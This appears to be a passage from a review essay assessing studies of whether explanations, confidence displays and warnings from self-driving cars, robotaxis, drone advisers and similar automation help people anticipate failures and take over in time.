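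The late explanation may have been unpopular because it was long. One version described an erratic red car, its three lane changes, the possibility that its driver was ill or drunk, and the construction zone. In English this is about 35 words, which take 12 to 14 seconds to speak, so a driver who listened to the end would have had almost none of her 15 seconds left. One participant understood the beep but then forgot to take over "because the explanation distracted me".

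These are preferences, and Wiehr and colleagues do not report how quickly or how well anyone took over. They had planned to test 48 people but stopped at 23 because of the pandemic. Ratings of workload and trust mostly did not differ, though people felt more time pressure with the beep alone. The researchers also doubt that a car could often give 30 seconds' notice. It might be able to warn of a construction site that far ahead, but not of another driver about to run a red light.

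They do cite an earlier experiment in which an early message about the right manoeuvre, in sound and pictures, helped drivers respond faster and with more time to spare before a collision. But the message told drivers what to do as well as why, and a driver who hears which way to steer can respond faster without understanding why the car has handed back control.

### When the explanation is wrong

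All of these experiments used correct explanations. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) also tested incorrect ones in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*. In a simulator, a small humanoid robot on the dashboard announced events and asked drivers to take over. Everything it said was accurate for 15 drivers, while for another 15, one of every three pieces of information about an event was false.

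Drivers with the inaccurate robot took an average of 2.45 seconds to take over after the request, compared with 1.54 seconds for the others. The researchers think these drivers were checking the robot's statements against the road before acting. Checking an unreliable source is sensible, but in the earlier example of a car travelling at 50 km/h, 50 metres from an obstacle, the 0.9-second delay would use up a third of the time available before braking has to begin.

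The same experiment compared two ways of giving reasons. In the first drive, the robot gave the event and the reason together. In the second, it gave only the event, and drivers could ask for more information. Takeover times did not differ significantly between the two drives (p = 0.91). Nine of the 30 drivers never asked for more information. Because all drivers had the two versions in the same order, practice could have hidden a difference.

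Inaccurate information also made drivers less likely to obey the request, but only when they had to ask for reasons. When the robot volunteered its reasons, compliance was about the same whether or not they were true. Taylor and colleagues take this as a sign that a full explanation can keep trust high in a system that doesn't deserve it. But drivers refused only nine requests in the entire experiment, and refusing was harmless because the simulated car then avoided the obstacle by itself.

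The experiment shows that false explanations can slow takeovers. It does not show that accurate ones speed them up compared with a plain request, because every driver received some information. The slowdown matters for methods like CW-Net, whose concept labels were often wrong in the 2024 evaluation. Drivers who notice a few wrong labels may start checking all of them, and those who miss them may come to trust the labels too much.

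### Confidence displays and plain warnings

A display of the car's confidence avoids some of the trouble with wording. It gives no reason, but a driver can read it at a glance and start preparing before any takeover request. In *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a master's thesis from the University of Toronto, drivers in a simulator had either a continuous display of the automation's reliability, a takeover request six seconds before each failure, or no display. Only some of the failures had a visible cue on the road, as when an automated car approaches a junction it can't handle.

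Both displays improved takeovers compared with no display. For failures with a cue on the road, drivers with the reliability display appeared to take over sooner and better than those with the request. This comes close to a test of anticipation, because a driver who sees the reliability fall and a junction ahead can work out what is about to happen and act before a request would have sounded. Drivers also put their hands on the wheel sooner and had better situation awareness when there was a cue, so part of the benefit came from the cues themselves.

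Hopkins also reviews earlier displays by Beller, Helldin, Stockert and Kraft, each with colleagues, and by Seppelt and Lee. Their effects on attention and trust vary a good deal:

| Display | When it appeared | Response | Attention and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beller: a cartoon face with a doubtful look | 3 seconds before an uncertain situation | Minimum time to collision 1.1 seconds longer | Better situation awareness, more trust |
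| Helldin: reliability on a seven-level scale | Continuously | Faster takeovers | Less trust, more attention to another task |
| Stockert: a green, yellow or red bar | Continuously | Braking 4 seconds sooner after a failure | More trust, less attention to another task |
| Seppelt and Lee: the limits of cruise control | Continuously | Faster, more consistent braking and no collisions | More appropriate reliance |
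| Kraft: six indicators of what the car recognised | Continuously | Not compared here | More time looking at the display than at the road |

Drivers' responses improved in every experiment that compared them, which is a better record than explanations in words have. But the comparison is not fair. Beller's team knew which situations would be uncertain and made the face appear three seconds before each. Their experiment shows that drivers benefit from a timely warning, but not whether a real car could give one at the right time. Helldin's display followed visibility outside the car, which a car can measure, so it is more realistic for snow or fog than for a pedestrian the system has misclassified.

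Beller's experiment did avoid the common weakness of using a signal that always means the driver should brake. The face appeared in uncertain situations, only some of which required the driver to act, so drivers had to look at the road and decide, as they would with any warning that is sometimes false.

When time is short, a plain warning can be almost as useful as an explanation. Hopkins describes an experiment by Naujoks and Neukum in which an alert two seconds before a failure reduced the braking that drivers needed and left them more time before a possible collision. In another experiment, by Naujoks and colleagues, the car issued takeover requests when lane markings ended or the road curved sharply. The drivers managed to take over, but most could not explain the reason for the requests, so they would have been no better prepared for a similar failure that came without an alert.

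Dogan and colleagues (2017) came closer to testing understanding. They told drivers that a traffic-jam assistant worked only below 50 km/h, then compared takeovers when it switched off at that speed with takeovers when it switched off for no visible reason. Drivers who could see the limit coming used their correct mental model to predict when the assistant would stop, and they monitored more closely. According to Hopkins, however, they took over no better. She attributes this to where they were looking, since they had to watch the speedometer instead of the traffic to know when the car would reach 50 km/h.

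## What explanations do for passengers

In May 2026 Elliot Slade was riding back to San Francisco in a Waymo robotaxi when it came to a construction zone on Highway 101. The car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). A driver who foresaw this could have braked, but a correct prediction helps a passenger only if they can brace, ask the car to stop, call for help or refuse the ride.

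Bracing is the quickest of these. A passenger can sit back and hold on, and she has until the impact to do it. In the earlier example of a car travelling at 50 km/h towards an obstacle 50 metres ahead, a driver must brake within 2.6 seconds, but a passenger has 3.6 seconds to brace. She also needs to predict only the car's motion, not a failure, because a justified emergency stop throws her forward as hard as a mistaken one. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* relays a TechCrunch report that test drivers for Waymo and its competitor Zoox suffered sprains and whiplash from sudden stops and other mistakes. A false alarm does little harm if all she does is hold on.

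Asking the car to stop takes longer, because the car has to find somewhere to pull over. The request may also depend on the part that is failing. For example, a planner that ignores traffic cones would have to choose where to stop among them. The design in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) includes an emergency override that would let a passenger take control if nobody else could, but she would have to start driving with very little warning.

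A call to a remote assistant is unlikely to prevent a crash that is seconds away, though it can help once the car is stuck. Passengers who are asleep can't call. Austin, Texas, recorded 99 emergency calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026).

Declining a ride requires the least precise prediction, because the passenger needs to know only the conditions in which the car tends to fail. Engadget notes that Waymo has issued recalls after its cars drove into flooded streets, closed roads and construction zones. Someone who knew about the flooding could take another taxi on a wet night. One rider interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) "more or less" understood the cars' limits, and trusted the cars for that reason. Others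 trusted them because governments regulate them and companies test them in stages, but neither reason helps a passenger judge a particular trip.

### What passenger studies measure

Researchers could test these uses directly, for instance by asking people when they would brace or whether they would take the next ride in heavy rain, but most ask how passengers feel. In *When2Talk* (2026), a study of when an in-car assistant should speak, participants rated whether the assistant's timing was appropriate, whether it interrupted them and how much they trusted it. *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) compared interfaces that gave 206 people more or less information. Participants chose an action in each situation, then rated their confidence, their comfort and their trust in the car.

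These measures are sensible for a company that wants people to accept its cars, but they can favor explanations that are worse at helping passengers anticipate failures. A useful explanation should make passengers less comfortable when the car is about to fail. Suppose passengers take ten drives, one of which ends in a failure, and rate their comfort at 5 out of 10 without an explanation. A soothing explanation raises the rating to 6 on every drive. An informative one raises it to 6 on the nine good drives and lowers it to 4 just before the failure. The soothing explanation gets the higher average, 6.0 against 5.8, although it gives no warning. Researchers could measure foresight with the same ratings if they collected them just before the outcome and compared the failed drive with the others.

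Atakishiyev and colleagues give one reason why such comparisons are scarce. Their framework covers what the car is doing and why, but largely leaves out projection, the third level of situation awareness, which means anticipating what will happen next. They suggest that projection matters less to users, who care mostly about the current scene. But a passenger who wants to brace needs to know what is coming.

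### Wrong explanations of correct driving

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) tested how people react when a car drives well but explains itself badly. In an online experiment, 232 people watched simulated drives of 10 to 30 seconds, in which the car announced its action and the reason for it in speech and on the dashboard. Each person saw nine situations three times, with identical driving but a different explanation each time. If the car was braking for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." A second version gave the right action but named a cyclist as the reason. A third got both wrong, saying that the car was merging right because of a cyclist.

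| Outcome | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

All the differences between versions were significant. The researchers expected most of them but were surprised by the lower ratings of driving ability, because the car drove equally well in all three versions.

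The researchers wrote the errors, so participants were in one sense mistaken to treat them as evidence of how the simulated car drove. On a real car, errors in the explanations might be such evidence. If the explanation and the planner use the same detections, a car that announces a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing may also be planning for a cyclist. In the Tempe crash, the car kept changing its label for the woman, which spoiled its predictions of where she was going.

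A passenger who reasons this way can justify a large drop in confidence. Suppose one car in ten has a perception fault. Faulty cars name the obstacle wrongly in 30% of their announcements, and cars without a fault do so in 3%. After one wrong announcement, the chance that this car is faulty rises from 10% to about 53%. If the car then completes the manoeuvre safely, the chance falls only to about 52%, assuming faulty cars succeed 95% of the time and the others 99%. But if a separate language model writes the explanations and makes mistakes at the same rate in every car, a wrong announcement leaves the chance at 10%.

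Doubting a car's driving because its explanation is wrong is reasonable when the two are likely to share a fault, but a passenger usually can't tell whether they do. Kaufman and colleagues write that linking the two "may be an intuitive and correct assumption". They also consider separate indicators to reassure riders that the car can drive well even when its explanation is wrong, but warn that these could mislead if the two systems are connected. Such reassurance would have misled the driver in Motional's cyclist tests, who was right to suspect the planner.

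Participants also rated the car's driving ability 0.45 points lower when the action it wrongly announced would have caused a crash than when that action would have been harmless. This too can be reasonable if they took the announcement as the car's real plan.

The experiment may exaggerate the effect. Participants saw the same drive three times with only the explanation changed, so they could easily guess what the researchers were studying. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the repetition may have affected the ratings. The experiment also had no version without an explanation, so it cannot show whether accurate explanations made people more confident than no explanation would have.

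The study also can't show whether anyone foresaw a failure. The researchers excluded three situations from the analysis because the car had driven imperfectly in them, so there were no failures left to predict. Even with accurate explanations, participants chose to take control from a car that was driving correctly 63% of the time. To test foresight, researchers could include some drives in which a misidentified obstacle later causes a bad manoeuvre and others in which only the announcement is wrong. If passengers could tell the two apart, they would be learning more from the errors than a general distrust of the car.

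Passengers would also need to see the road to check an explanation against it. Blind passengers can't do this, so a wrong spoken explanation may sound just as good to them as a correct one. Participants in *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision passengers, described trusting other people as an everyday habit. An inaccurate explanation could make these passengers more comfortable without giving any sign that something was wrong.

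### Vague explanations can hide the fault

A car that mistakes another car for a van can still give a correct explanation by announcing a "vehicle". Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, tested whether passengers are better off with this vaguer wording. In a virtual-reality simulator, 39 people took three rides of roughly four to five and a half minutes each and could not take control. On one ride, the spoken explanations were vague enough to hide any perception error, for example by calling a traffic light of any colour a "traffic sign". The other two rides had specific explanations, with one error in 22 on one ride, which the researchers call a 5% error rate, and 12 errors in 24 on the other. None of the errors affected the driving.

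| Average | Vague | Specific, 5% errors | Specific, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (1–7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over (1–7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Passengers were significantly more anxious on the ride with many exposed errors than on either of the others. On that ride, they also more often pressed a button to report that the car's decisions or explanations made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations made passengers feel less safe, but the results don't support this. Feelings of safety on the vague ride did not differ significantly from those on either specific ride, and the average was almost the same as on the ride with one error.

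Passengers' low anxiety on the vague ride shows why comfort cannot be used to measure how well people anticipate errors. Because the wording concealed every error, passengers would have heard the same explanations however often the car misidentified things. One participant wrote that with general terms it "feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". A company that chose explanations by how comfortable they made passengers would therefore have the most reason to use vague ones when its perception system was least accurate.

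Exposing an error doesn't necessarily help a passenger either, because the error may not affect the driving. Confusing a car with a van rarely does, but failing to recognise a green light might. One participant sensibly made this kind of distinction, wanting more control "particularly at traffic lights" after the car had announced that working traffic lights were switched off. This comes close to predicting where the car's driving might fail, although it never did in this simulation.

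The evidence that exposed errors make people want to take over is weaker. People wanted to take over significantly more on the ride with many errors than on the vague ride (p = 0.017), but these rides differed in both detail and errors. Their wish to take over did not differ significantly between the two specific rides (p = 0.61), which differed mainly in the number of errors. The same 39 people could have wanted to take over more simply because they heard more about what the car was doing.

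An earlier paper from the same group, *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), favours that explanation. Passengers had a stronger wish to take over on the specific ride that had one error than on the vague ride (p = 0.037). Omeiza and colleagues suggest that detail helped passengers predict and judge the car's actions, so passengers wanted control when the car drove differently from how they would have. This would be a step towards foresight, but the researchers did not ask passengers to predict anything.

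The two papers should not count as independent evidence. They appear to describe the same 39 people, since the participants' backgrounds and average ratings match. The 2024 paper corrects for its three comparisons by multiplying each p-value by three, which would turn 0.037 into 0.11. Each version appears to have had its own route through the simulated town, so the routes may explain some of the differences.

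### Before the action or after the incident

An explanation can help a passenger brace only if it comes before the car acts. One of Omeiza's participants asked for explanations a few metres earlier, to know that the car was going to stop. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019), a simulator study from the University of Michigan, varied the timing. The simulated car could drive itself for a whole trip and encountered events such as an approaching police vehicle or another car swerving. Depending on the condition, it explained what it would do before acting, explained its action afterwards, gave no explanation, or asked for permission to act.

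People trusted the car more when it explained its actions before taking them, and they preferred this version to the other three, according to the University of Michigan Robotics Institute's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?*. Explanations given after the car acted did little to increase trust. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the versions.

Advance notice tells a passenger what the car will do, so she no longer has to predict it. That may be all she needs to brace herself. But she still has to judge whether the plan is good, and trust ratings do not measure whether she can. If she hears "changing lane to the left" and sees a motorcycle there, the early explanation should lower her trust in the car.

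An explanation given after an incident could still help passengers decide whether to stay in the car or ride again. *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Molaei, Robert and Banovic, 2025) studied what people would ask. Seventeen participants watched six 30-second videos from inside a car, including two crashes and two near-crashes, and typed questions to the car after each. A researcher secretly wrote the replies. Participants believed the cars were self-driving, but humans had driven them.

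They asked more than 300 questions. About 24% were attempts to repair their trust, for instance by finding out whether anyone was hurt or how the car would get out of the snow. Another 23% were about what such cars can do and how they work. A further 18.5% tested a theory about what had happened, 18.5% challenged the car's decisions, and 15.5% were about the car's surroundings and condition.

Some participants also tried to control the car through the conversation, asking it to slow down or to pull over if it was safe. One asked, "Should I call for assistance?" A system that only answers questions would be of little use to these passengers, who wanted it to pass on a request.

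People had few or no questions about the uneventful drives. If real passengers behave the same way, they won't ask about a fault before it causes trouble, so an explanation meant to warn them early will have to appear without their asking.

In a second experiment by Molaei and colleagues, 83 people watched only crashes and near-crashes. Those who read a written account of each event scored a median of 65 on a quiz about it, compared with 57 for those who got no explanation and 58 for those who could only ask questions. Letting people ask questions as well as read the account did not raise the score further. The researchers based the accounts and the quiz on the same expert notes, so people could do well by remembering what they had read. Everyone saw the outcome before getting any explanation, so the quiz tested understanding after the event.

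The answers were least reliable on the questions most relevant to the next ride, which were general ones such as whether rain or heavy traffic makes driving harder for the car. The language model, a version of GPT-3, was about 95% accurate on questions about the events in the videos, for which it had the experts' notes. On questions that went beyond those events, it was 61% accurate in one group and 48% in the other. A newer model would probably be more accurate about self-driving cars in general, but passengers could not learn from it about a limit that the car's developers had not yet found.

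## Operators who supervise drones, aircraft and other systems

People who supervise drones or an aircraft's automation can change the plan to prevent a mistake they foresee, which a passenger can rarely do. They may also have more time than a driver, because many of these systems propose an action before carrying it out. With these systems, the operator's main task is to accept good proposals and reject bad ones.

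Operators often have to divide their attention among several systems. In *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), one person supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones each. Nobody could read explanations for 800 drones, so the display has to describe what each group is doing. Monitoring even a few drones can be demanding. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), online participants monitored several drones and rated their workload. The median rating was 66 and 72.5 out of 100 in two simpler scenarios, but 86 and 84.5 in two where several events happened at once and at least one drone failed to respond correctly. The median was 74 in another scenario with simultaneous events, where participants didn't have to look away from the map to a video feed. Switching between the map and video may therefore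 add to the workload.

Operators may also be far from the system. McTigue, Parisi and colleagues put the communication delay with a crew on a Mars mission at up to 20 minutes each way. At the longest delay, a controller on Earth would see a fault 20 minutes late and her instruction would take another 20 minutes to arrive, so she would have to foresee a failure at least 40 minutes ahead to prevent it.

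Operators have one advantage over most drivers: their employers can train them. If engineers know that a system fails in dust storms, an instructor can simply tell operators and test them on it. Explanations matter more for failure conditions that nobody has identified yet.

### Landing a probe with an unreliable adviser

In the simulated Mars landing, Srivastava and colleagues left participants to discover such a condition themselves. In two online experiments, each with 90 novices, participants commanded a spacecraft in Mars orbit and decided whether to land a probe on a proposed trajectory or abort. Some first saw contextual information: the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Everyone then studied six charts of the trajectory, which showed heating, acceleration and other factors, and made an initial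 decision. After the AI adviser gave its recommendation, they made a final decision.

In the first experiment, the adviser was always right. The initial decisions of participants with contextual information typically matched the adviser's 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 60% to 85% for those without it. But final agreement averaged about 90% in every group, because people without the information changed more of their answers to match the adviser's. The same rate of agreement can therefore come from understanding the situation or from deferring to the adviser.

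Deferring was a worse strategy in the second experiment, where the adviser was right 60% of the time and failed in certain weather. Contextual information did not significantly change how often people ended up agreeing with the adviser overall (p = 0.08), but it made them less likely to accept wrong advice (p = 0.0006). People who had this information still accepted about two in five wrong recommendations.

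Srivastava and colleagues conclude that contextual information helped people find the adviser's "error boundary", the conditions in which it fails. They inferred this from participants' decisions and did not ask them to describe the conditions. But someone who saw a dust storm near the landing site could decide to abort and stick to that decision when the adviser disagreed, without learning when the adviser fails. People without contextual information never saw the weather, so they had little chance of connecting it with the adviser's mistakes.

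Agreement across all cases is even weaker evidence. The researchers treat 60% as the ideal rate because the adviser was right 60% of the time. But someone who accepted 60% of recommendations at random would also match that rate, and would decide correctly in only 52% of cases (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

Even the separate figures for right and wrong advice measure only how well people judge a trajectory when they can see the adviser's recommendation. To test whether people can anticipate the adviser's mistakes, researchers could show them the weather and ask whether the next recommendation will be wrong, before showing them the charts or the recommendation. People could answer reliably only if they had learned the pattern in the adviser's mistakes.

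Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared contextual information with a one-sentence explanation of the recommendation, for example that the heating looked risky. People made the right final decision about 70% of the time with neither and about 80% with either or both, with no significant differences between the types of support. However, people who had only the explanation were slightly more inclined to change their answers to match the recommendation.

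The follow-up was only partly a new experiment, because the researchers reused their earlier data for the group with no support and the group with only contextual information. The explanations also made the mistakes somewhat easier to spot, because when the advice was wrong, they cited charts that contradicted it or were ambiguous. A real system may cite a chart that seems to support its mistake. Participants received no feedback after the practice rounds, so they could not confirm which recommendations had been wrong. An operator who learns the outcome of each mission might find the pattern sooner.

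The effect on response time is unclear. The 2023 paper reports no response times, and participants had no time limit. In the follow-up, people took longer when they had more information, and longest when they also had to mark each chart as good or bad. But the follow-up reports a time of roughly 3 seconds for the group without support, which is hard to believe for reading six charts and making two decisions. In both studies, the added information increased mental demand.

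### Accepting and rejecting advice about drones

Researchers who study unmanned vehicles usually call explanations "transparency". A widely used scheme has three levels: the system's goals, the reasons for its advice, and the predicted outcome of following that advice. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) compared three amounts of transparency. Participants managed several unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an AI agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. The recommended plan was wrong in three of every eight missions. Participants performed better with more transparency, and their workload and response time did not increase.

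Overall performance does not show whether people accepted more good advice or rejected more bad advice. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews experiments in which people did both. Later experiments at the University of Western Australia have mostly found that people improved only at accepting good advice.

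*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) gives the clearest figures. In the experiment, 131 students chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and allow for conditions such as rain on a vehicle's route. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Students had 25 seconds to choose and then learned whether they and the adviser had been right.

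For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the adviser gave each factor. For the other half, it also showed how the adviser had calculated each vehicle's scores, including the conditions it had taken into account. If it had left out the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart. In a tenth of the cases where the advice was right, the chart contained an error that did not affect the recommendation, so students who rejected the advice whenever they found a mistake would sometimes be wrong.

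Half of the students also saw how confident the adviser was. These are the results for the other half:

| Average | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time to a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1–10) | 4.6 | 4.3 |

All these differences were significant except the one for wrong advice. In 100 missions, students with the detailed display would reject about 7 correct recommendations instead of 11, but they would still catch only about 18 of the 25 wrong ones. If we treat wrong advice as the failure, the display reduced false alarms without raising the hit rate. The drop in false alarms accounts for almost all of the rise in sensitivity (d′) from 1.8 to 2.2.

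One possible explanation is that students overlooked some mistakes that appeared only as a missing symbol. They may also have used the extra detail to confirm advice they already meant to follow.

The adviser was also less accurate than the students. In 20 practice missions without advice, the students chose the right vehicle 84% of the time and took 14 seconds on average. With advice, they were right about 82% of the time using the basic display and 86% using the detailed one. The comparison is imprecise because they had more practice by the time they received advice, but the advice may have mainly helped them choose faster.

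### When people check the advice

If operators look closely at explanations only when they expect a mistake, explanations will help them least with a system that is usually right. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, varied how often an automated adviser was right. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, more transparency helped people reject wrong advice from a less reliable adviser, but not from a highly reliable one. This is discouraging for safety-critical systems, whose failures are usually rare.

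A confidence rating could show operators when to look more closely. In the 2024 experiment, the adviser labelled each recommendation either "highly confident" (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat confident" (right 60% of the time). Students who saw these labels did no better overall than those who didn't, but the labels changed which mistakes they caught. They rejected 74% of wrong advice labelled "somewhat confident" but only 64% of wrong advice labelled "highly confident". They also took longer over the "somewhat confident" recommendations, about 12.0 seconds compared with 10.3.

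Another approach is to let operators decide when they need more detail. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tried this with an adviser that was right 80% of the time. In their first experiment, 73 students asked for the detailed display on 39% of missions, mostly those they had rated as harder. They were no more accurate than when the researchers chose the display, and they reported a higher workload. Under this arrangement, operators would probably scrutinize a wrong recommendation least when the mission looks easy.

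When the researchers chose the display in that experiment, more detail raised acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92%. It did not significantly change d′, decision time or how often participants rejected wrong advice. This result somewhat weakens the case for transparency, but the researchers report that more detail improved accuracy and reduced decision time and workload across their drone experiments taken together.

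In the same experiment, students saw the mission's conditions for six seconds and rated its difficulty before each recommendation appeared. Researchers could also ask them at that point how likely the adviser was to be wrong, which would show whether they had learned when to expect its mistakes.

The recommendation itself may discourage checking. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students did a similar task, with a recommendation on half the missions. Some also saw the system's calculations, which could contain errors, and judged whether they were accurate. With a recommendation, students chose the right vehicle more often and decided faster, but those who saw the calculations were worse at telling accurate ones from inaccurate ones. Scoring only the students' choices would not have revealed this drawback.

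### Air traffic control and remote assistance

Air traffic controllers already use software that can help them without telling them what to do. Gegoff and colleagues give the example of a list that ranks pairs of aircraft by how close the software predicts they will come. Their results imply that if the software also suggested a new heading for one aircraft, controllers might act faster but be less likely to notice an error in the list. This extrapolates from students choosing drones to professionals managing live traffic. Tatasciore and colleagues include air traffic control among the fields where earlier work found that transparency can help people use automation more accurately, but this finding doesn't establish that controllers can predict when the software will be wrong.

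The drone experiments may be more relevant to a remote assistant who helps a driverless car that has stopped. Suppose a car is stuck behind a parked lorry and proposes a path round it, which the assistant can approve or reject. If the car has failed to detect a cyclist beside the lorry, its display will show a clear path, and the assistant has to find the cyclist in the video, which is similar to noticing that the rain symbol is missing. The car is stationary, so the assistant has time to check unless other cars are waiting for help. At 11 seconds per decision, the fourth car in a queue would wait about 33 seconds before the assistant looked at it.

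A remote operator who must stop a moving car has much less time. If the video and the braking command together add half a second of delay, a car at 50 km/h travels another 7 metres before it responds. In the earlier example with an obstacle 50 metres ahead, the operator would have 2.1 seconds instead of 2.6 before braking must begin. Experiments in which people have 25 seconds or more to judge a proposal are weak evidence about this task.

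### Trained operators and novices

Most of the detailed results come from students and online participants. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite experiments with experts in nuclear plant control, ship navigation and the supervision of automated driving, and report that these generally support transparency too. The experts often monitored automation and intervened if necessary, while the students judged one recommendation at a time, so it is hard to say which group gained more.

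For experts who monitor systems, response times are more informative than agreement. Van de Merwe and colleagues' review includes evidence that transparent displays helped operators respond faster to system upsets, and some evidence that they helped drone operators begin evasive manoeuvres sooner. Faster responses help operators intervene in time, but they are not evidence that operators foresaw the problem.

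In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), pilots made decisions about ice forming on their aircraft with an adviser whose displayed confidence changed from case to case. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, these pilots were less likely to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only the adviser's overall reliability. The students gained no such overall benefit from confidence labels, although the comparison between the two groups is rough.

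Training may not be the reason, because the two groups had different advisers. When the pilots' adviser showed low confidence, it was right only 25% of the time, so a pilot who always did the opposite would have been right in 75% of those cases. Some pilots reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, which meant they also rejected it when it was correct. The students' adviser was right 60% of the time when it was less confident, so the same strategy would have made their decisions worse. To find out what training adds, researchers would have to give pilots and novices the same adviser and confidence display, then compare how many of the adviser's mistakes each group predicts.

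## Why a correct prediction may not lead to a safe intervention

The pilots who always rejected low-confidence advice caught the adviser's mistakes but also rejected good advice. A driver who intervenes whenever she suspects a mistake will likewise sometimes intervene when the car is right, and she has less time to think. Even when she correctly predicts a mistake, she may be looking elsewhere or still reading the display when it happens, or she may rush and do the wrong thing.

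A driver's knowledge of her car's planner doesn't help her protect a cyclist she doesn't see. The San Antonio driver hardly looked at the road in the last five seconds, although the NTSB concluded that he understood his system's limits. A display can make this worse, because a car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres during a two-second look at a screen.

### Reading against the clock

People need time to act on even a one-word message. *Timing Matters* (Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues, 2025) measured this with a computer game in which seventeen people steered a figure between three lanes to collect coins. A colour word such as "red" appeared for two seconds, and players then had nine seconds to collect coins of that colour. They took 2.58 seconds on average to act on the word. An earlier model of attention had predicted that a simple explanation needs to come about 3 seconds ahead, and Bairy and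 colleagues take their result as support for that figure.

In the earlier example of a car travelling at 50 km/h, 50 metres from an obstacle, the driver had to brake within 2.6 seconds. If the display shows the problem after one second and she takes another 2.58 seconds to act, she presses the brake as the car hits the obstacle.

This comparison is rough. The times in the game may include waiting for a coin of the right colour to come within reach, and drivers have far more practice at braking than these players had at the game. On the other hand, the colour words were instructions, so players given "red" knew what to collect, while a driver given "close to cyclist" still has to work out what to do.

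The experiment also can't show that three seconds is the best lead time, because Bairy and colleagues did not vary it. They could have shown the word one, two, three or four seconds before people had to act and counted how many acted in time. The experiment can't show how timing affects workload either, since participants rated their workload only once, after the game. Some of the reported statistics are doubtful. With 17 people, the correlation of 0.39 between mental demand and self-rated performance would normally give a p-value of about 0.12, but the paper reports 0.017.

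Time pressure can also change how people use an explanation. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to act as doctors treating sick aliens. Participants read each alien's symptoms and a set of rules, then chose a medicine. An AI recommended one and gave an intermediate symptom as the reason. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, and otherwise either a wrong medicine or one that worked but treated fewer symptoms.

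In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes with or without timers on the screen. One timer gave them 60 seconds for each alien and turned red when it ran out, but they could still answer. The timers made everyone faster. When the recommendation and its reason appeared with the question, the timers also made people follow bad advice significantly more often. Under time pressure, people who made a first decision before seeing the advice followed bad advice less often but took longer. Overall accuracy was similar, presumably because people who accept advice readily also accept more of the good advice.

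A smaller experiment, in which 159 people worked both with and without timers, gave a weaker result. When the advice came first, the share of bad advice that people followed rose from 51% to 56% under time pressure, which was not statistically significant. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who had worked with timers tended to keep working faster without them, which would have made the difference harder to detect.

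In a car, accepting the advice means letting the car carry on. If time pressure affects drivers in the same way, a reasonable-sounding explanation could make a driver less likely to intervene just when she has least time to check it. The evidence for this is indirect, because the participants under time pressure still spent about 40 seconds on each alien. Having people judge for themselves before they see the explanation is a possible remedy, but it is too slow for an emergency. In the smaller experiment, it raised the average time under pressure from 39 to 56 seconds.

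### Knowing that the car will fail, but not when or what to do

Suppose the planner never takes cyclists into account and the emergency brake fails on one approach in 50. A driver who knows both facts can correctly predict a 2% chance of a collision, but her prediction is the same for every approach. She can take over near every cyclist, which will be unnecessary 49 times out of 50, or leave the car alone and miss the one approach where the brake fails. To do better, she needs a sign that distinguishes that approach from the others.

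A driver may also know why the car is making a mistake but not how to correct it. When a simulated car braked for no reason in one of the experiments described earlier, most drivers failed to override it with the accelerator. Near a cyclist, whether to brake or steer depends on the traffic behind and beside the car. It also depends on whether the emergency brake activates, because a driver who swerves at that moment has to steer a car that is already braking hard.

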